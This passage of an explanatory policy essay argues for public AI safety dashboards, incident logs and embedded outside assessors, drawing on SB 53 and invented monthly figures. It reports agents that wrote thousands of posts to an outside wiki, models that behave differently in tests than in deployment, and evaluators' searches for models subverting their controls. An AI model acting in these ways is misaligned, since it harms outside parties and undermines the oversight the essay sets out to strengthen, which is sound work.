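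Security is a stronger reason for secrecy, at least for a while. A detailed account of how an agent escaped could help someone repeat the escape before other companies had fixed the same weakness. Once they have fixed it, this argument is usually much weaker, but SB 53's exemption from records requests does not expire. The state could publish most reports after a delay and withhold the few that would still be dangerous, such as a description of how a model helped with a biological weapon.

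Trade secrecy can justify withholding a training method or a piece of code, but it seldom justifies withholding the fact that a model injured someone. Under SB 53, large developers may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from the safety frameworks they must publish. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This rule would also suit incident reports, and California could apply it to them instead of exempting them all from public disclosure.

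Publishing incident reports could draw more attention to one dramatic event than to a common failure that harms far more people. It could also make the companies that search hardest for incidents look the worst, as on status pages. These problems are better reasons to publish usage figures and explain how each company searches for incidents than to withhold every report, because customers who know which model failed, when and how can check whether the failure affected them.

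Customers are unlikely to get that information reliably through voluntary disclosure. According to CalMatters, a group including Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani studied 13 AI companies and found that only three regularly reported incidents.

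## What a public AI safety dashboard should show

Most of what AI companies publish about their models' safety comes from tests, not everyday use. When OpenAI releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that describes the model's risks and safety test results. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, which lists these cards, sends readers elsewhere for reports on data requests, content moderation and child safety.

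### What developers publish now

OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) brought some test results together so that people could compare models after launch. It covered banned content, factual errors, conflicting instructions and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Every rate was calculated over a set of test prompts or questions. OpenAI called the results a "snapshot" and a subset of its safety evaluations, and promised to update them "periodically". The tests of factual accuracy ran without web browsing, so they didn't measure the accuracy of a chatbot that looks things up before it answers.

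One measure on the hub, "goodness@0.1", avoided the weakness of an average by measuring how safely a model responds to the 10% of jailbreak techniques that work best on each prompt. Suppose that on every prompt, nine out of ten techniques fail and the tenth succeeds. The model's average score is 90%, but its goodness@0.1 is zero.

Tests also become less informative as models approach perfect scores. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported that recent models did almost perfectly on its standard test for banned content. It planned to stop publishing that test and use a harder one, with conversations that resemble real traffic. The new test is better for tracking progress, but its scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. Models may also act differently during tests than in deployment. OpenAI's *Research and releases* lists a study of the gaps between agents' behaviour in safety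 evaluations and in production.

Companies have published some live figures too, several of which appeared earlier:

| Publication | Denominator | Slices | Period covered | Updates | Source of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's system cards | Mostly test prompts | Types of risk | One model release | With releases, plus addenda | Mostly tests |
| OpenAI's evaluations hub | Test prompts and questions | Four kinds of test, with detail on severe harms | Snapshot of each model | "Periodically" | Tests |
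| OpenAI's estimates of user distress | Weekly users and messages | Three kinds of distress | One week | Published October 2025 | Live use |
| OpenAI's check of its forecasts for GPT-5.4 | Answers | 20 kinds of misbehaviour | Period after release | Published 2026 | Simulation and live use |
| Anthropic's study of Claude conversations | Conversations | Topic, type and severity | Mainly one week in December 2025 | Published 2026 | Live use |

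The live figures come from separate studies with different denominators and definitions, so they can't show whether last month was worse than the month before, or whether ChatGPT fails more often than Claude.

OpenAI has promised to publish Community Safety Reports regularly. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026, according to Sina's *OpenAI将于2027年初发布首份安全报告* (2026). The company says it will address violence, other threats to community safety, and how well its safeguards work. If the report contains only half-yearly totals, a fault that lasted one week in July would be hidden in a 26-week total published about six months later.

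OpenAI reported making more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. If the next count is 300, more users may have threatened violence, the detector may have improved, or staff may have started to refer milder cases. To tell these apart, a reader would need to know how many accounts the software flagged, how many of those accounts human reviewers checked, and whether the rules for a referral had changed.

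### One invented month, two dashboards

In a hypothetical example, a company's chatbot had 10 million conversations in November, and the company's public dashboard shows only "99.9% safe". The figure comes from an automatic detector that checked 8 million of those conversations and flagged 8,000, or 0.1%, as unsafe.

A fuller dashboard for the same month might look like this:

| Item | November (invented) |
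|---|---|
| Definition of an unsafe conversation | At least one answer that could lead to serious injury; unchanged since June |
| Traffic checked | 8 million of 10 million conversations; business accounts and temporary chats left out |
| Flagged by the detector | 8,000, of which about 6,000 were unsafe |
| Missed by the detector | About 4,000 |
| Unsafe conversations | About 10,000, or 0.125% (95% interval 0.11% to 0.15%) |
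| October, by the same method | 0.14% (0.12% to 0.17%) |
| Unsafe answers | 14,000 of 40 million, or 0.035% |
| People affected | 6,400 of 1.6 million, or 0.4% |
| Worst week in a declared slice | 24% of conversations in Icelandic |
| Incident log | November 11–20: an update garbled safety warnings in Icelandic. About 1,650 of 7,000 conversations were unsafe. A user reported the fault on November 18, and the company restored the old version on November 20. |
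| Outside check | An auditor regraded 2,000 conversations and recalculated the rates, but saw none of the unchecked traffic |

To estimate what the detector had missed, reviewers read 40,000 random unflagged conversations and found 20 unsafe ones (0.05%). At that rate, the detector would have missed about 4,000 of the 7,992,000 conversations it cleared. Adding the 6,000 correct flags gives a total of about 10,000 unsafe conversations. The corrected safe share is 99.875%, which still rounds to 99.9%, so the one-line dashboard was accurate.

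The company had also named three slices before the month began, and reviewers read extra conversations from each:

| Slice (invented) | Conversations checked | Flagged | Estimated unsafe | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 16,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 5% |
| Doses of medicine | 64,000 | 400 | 640 | 1% |
| Icelandic, other subjects | 21,000 | 420 | 1,680 | 8% |
| Everything else | 7,899,000 | 6,180 | 6,880 | 0.09% |
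| Total | 8,000,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 0.125% |

The detector caught only a fifth of the unsafe conversations in Icelandic, so a breakdown of its flags would have shown a rate of 2% instead of 8%. The 8% is a monthly average of nearly 24% during the ten days of the fault and 0.2% on the other 20 days. Across the whole service, the rate in the worst week was 0.17%, so a company that added only an overall "worst week" figure to its dashboard could still have reported that 99.8% of conversations were safe.

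### What each item adds and what it costs

The dashboard should show how the company defines failure and how that definition has changed, so that readers can tell when an apparent improvement comes only from a new definition. If the invented company stopped counting wrong doses of medicine, its total would fall by 640 without any change to the chatbot. OpenAI already publishes this kind of history for some documents. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a dated change log, and an entry from September 9 adds a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in every setting. The history should also record which model versions were in use, because a shift of users from one version to another could change the overall rate. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), for instance, distinguishes an Instant and a Thinking version of GPT-5.2. The main extra work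 comes when a definition changes, because the company should then grade at least one month by both the old and the new rules.

Rates per answer and per user, with the counts behind them, show how widely the harm spread. The invented company could add that 5,600 of the 6,400 affected people had one unsafe conversation each, while the other 800 had 4,400 between them. Knowing this requires linking conversations to accounts, which is intrusive and doesn't work for people who don't log in. For agents, it is often better to report rates per action. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest counting unauthorised attempts to use a tool per 1,000 tool calls, and recording how many of a model's errors led to irreversible actions.

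A company can publish absolute rates beside relative improvements with almost no extra work, since it needs the rates to calculate the improvements. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI writes that the model is "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison used difficult requests, some of them from real traffic. Like OpenAI's 65% reductions of 2025, this claim does not show how much danger remains. In the invented example, the rate fell by 11% from October to November. A company could call this progress in a press release, but the intervals overlap, so the change may be due to chance.

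The worst declared slices and the worst week in each are the most useful items for finding partial failures. Measuring them also takes less work than it appears. In the invented month, 6,000 extra conversations were enough for all three slices, or 200 hours of reading at two minutes each. In Icelandic, a sample of 500 unflagged conversations would contain about 33 unsafe ones. A slice with a very low failure rate would need a far larger sample, because of the sample-size limits described earlier, and the company should then publish a wide interval instead of a failure rate of zero.

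There is less research on changes over time. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 262 papers on how to validate AI agents, placing 105 in the category for agents' behaviour and only 14 in the one for whether a system stays valid over time. These counts don't measure the quality of the research, but they suggest that companies will have to work out much of the method for weekly figures themselves.

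The share of traffic checked and the detector's error rates take the most work to measure. Reading 40,000 unflagged conversations takes about 1,300 hours, or eight people working full-time for a month. Software can reduce this work. *Research and releases* describes an OpenAI method called LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth evaluating. A company would still need a random sample, because the classifiers may miss the same failures as the detector. Kasneci and Kasneci also recommend planting known errors to see how many the reviewers catch.

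OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring among the company's protections from training through deployment. How much monitoring protects users depends partly on how much traffic it covers. In the invented example, nobody checked two million conversations. If those were unsafe twice as often as the rest, they would add 5,000 unsafe conversations and raise the overall rate to 0.15%.

### Why the log should record how each fault came to light

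An incident log needs to record dates, scope, duration and, least obviously, who found the fault. On September 4, 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written to outside websites. The researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

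OpenAI then wrote that it was past time to set standards for sharing "misalignment incidents, not just misalignment properties of our models", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. Misalignment here means a model acting against its developer's or users' intentions. The distinction matters for a dashboard because a low rate of misbehaviour in tests is a property of a model, and the owners of the wiki would have learned nothing from it.

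Eleven days after the acknowledgement, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a process for tracking, investigating and disclosing such behaviour, and included six reports from the previous six months. According to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, the company also introduced a new way to report safety issues internally. Six reports are an improvement on none, but readers can't tell whether they are typical without knowing how many cases OpenAI considered and left out.

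If each log entry records how the fault was discovered, readers can count how many faults the company found itself. If customers or journalists find most of a company's faults, its monitoring is weak, however good its average is. The dates of each incident are more useful than the mean time to detection and recovery that Kasneci and Kasneci propose publishing, since such means are unreliable. The log's drawbacks are partly legal, as with public incident reports.

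### Objections

Once a company publishes results for three slices, its engineers have a reason to improve those three and neglect the rest. In the invented month, eliminating every failure in the declared slices would still leave 6,880 unsafe conversations elsewhere. An outside assessor could draw a few more slices at random from a long list after each month ends, so the company couldn't prepare for them. A random draw also avoids the statistical problem of searching for the worst result. A company could also improve a slice's results by making the chatbot refuse everything in it, so a dashboard should score both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals, as OpenAI's evaluations hub did.

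As with incident reports, a company should be able to delay an entry until it has fixed the fault, but only when the details would help someone cause harm. The hypothetical failure in Icelandic would not justify a delay, because it gave bad safety warnings to people who wanted good ones, and they needed to know at once. The company should state when it is withholding an entry, and the delay should have a time limit so that it can't do so indefinitely by saying the fault isn't fixed.

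The larger privacy risk is that demand for better figures encourages companies to read more private conversations, which hiding small counts doesn't prevent. For some traffic, such as temporary chats, it may be better to leave the conversations unchecked and publish their volume. The resulting gap in coverage protects privacy, so readers shouldn't automatically treat it as negligence.

The public will misread some of the numbers. A newspaper could report "10,000 dangerous conversations" without mentioning that the total was 8 million, as news reports blurred OpenAI's categories of distress in 2025. Clear denominators won't entirely prevent this. But a single figure of 99.9% also misleads people, including the Icelandic speakers who had a one-in-four chance of an unsafe conversation that week, and nobody can correct the mistake from that figure alone.

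The most open company may also look the worst, as happens with status pages. Suppose a rival has the same traffic and the same 10,000 unsafe conversations, but its detector catches only 30% of them and raises no false alarms. If it publishes only its flags, it can report 3,000 unsafe conversations and call itself 99.96% safe. If both companies had to publish how much their detectors miss, anyone could divide 3,000 by 0.3 and see that the two are equally safe. Detector error is the item that most needs a common rule, because a company that discloses it when others don't pays for extra reviewers and reports a worse headline figure.

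### Common forms and transparency indices

A common rule could build on the OECD's existing reporting framework, which grew out of the G7's Hiroshima process on AI. Companies answer its questions in their own words. In OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI describes how outside testers had access to versions of GPT-4o for several months before release, names METR and Apollo among its assessors, and refers readers to its system cards. Such answers help readers understand how a company works, but they are hard to compare, and a description of testing before a release can't reveal a fault that began afterwards. A short table with fixed fields for the denominator, the period, the share of traffic checked and the detector's error would be a small addition to the framework.

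Another approach is a transparency index, which puts pressure on companies by comparing them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) contains OpenAI's answers to one such survey. Asked about outside testing before release, the company named the US and UK AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and said that assessors had received both early and near-final versions of its o3 model. An index that asks this rewards companies for inviting testers. It could also ask for last month's failure rate in live use, and give no credit for a rate without a denominator. Bommasani's group found that few companies report incidents regularly, so many would probably score badly at first.

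Kasneci and Kasneci want organisations to track the gap between test scores and the rate of incidents in live use. This would do more than any other published proposal to show whether people are right to rely on system cards as much as they do. However, their paper is a perspective piece and doesn't demonstrate that a company can measure the gap reliably.

### Letting a few outsiders see everything

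A company can let a few independent assessors examine its internal data and report what they find, instead of publishing more itself. The assessors can read conversations that the company can't publish for privacy reasons, and attackers learn little from their conclusions.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff at METR, a non-profit evaluator, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

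OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, who will examine its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms differ. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce takes no payment and controls its own report, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce is not allowed to publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

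Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, in which six people will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI turned down.

Critics think OpenAI promised more access than its pilot provides. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but concludes that the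 scheme doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues that outside assessment helps validate the company's claims and protects against blind spots. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish. That delay is reasonable for a security flaw, but less so for a wrong failure rate, which the company can correct on the day it learns of the mistake.

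Assessors can't replace a dashboard. Neither Transluce's review of OpenAI's tests nor Apollo's search for subversion is designed to count how many ChatGPT users received dangerous answers last month. Both projects also end, while a bad update can be released in any week. Assessors would, however, be well placed to check a dashboard's figures. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a similar role, in which evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims and report publicly. This works better when the claims are precise, because an assessor can disprove "fewer than 1% of conversations about suicide were unsafe in November" but not "our model is safer than ever".

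Redactions are a weak point in public safety reporting. Companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could withdraw at any time and remove non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting detail was removed without a note. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is clearer. It opens by stating that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. The auditor of a safety dashboard could sign a similar statement every month, listing any slice of the data the company had withheld and saying whether including it would have changed the headline figure.
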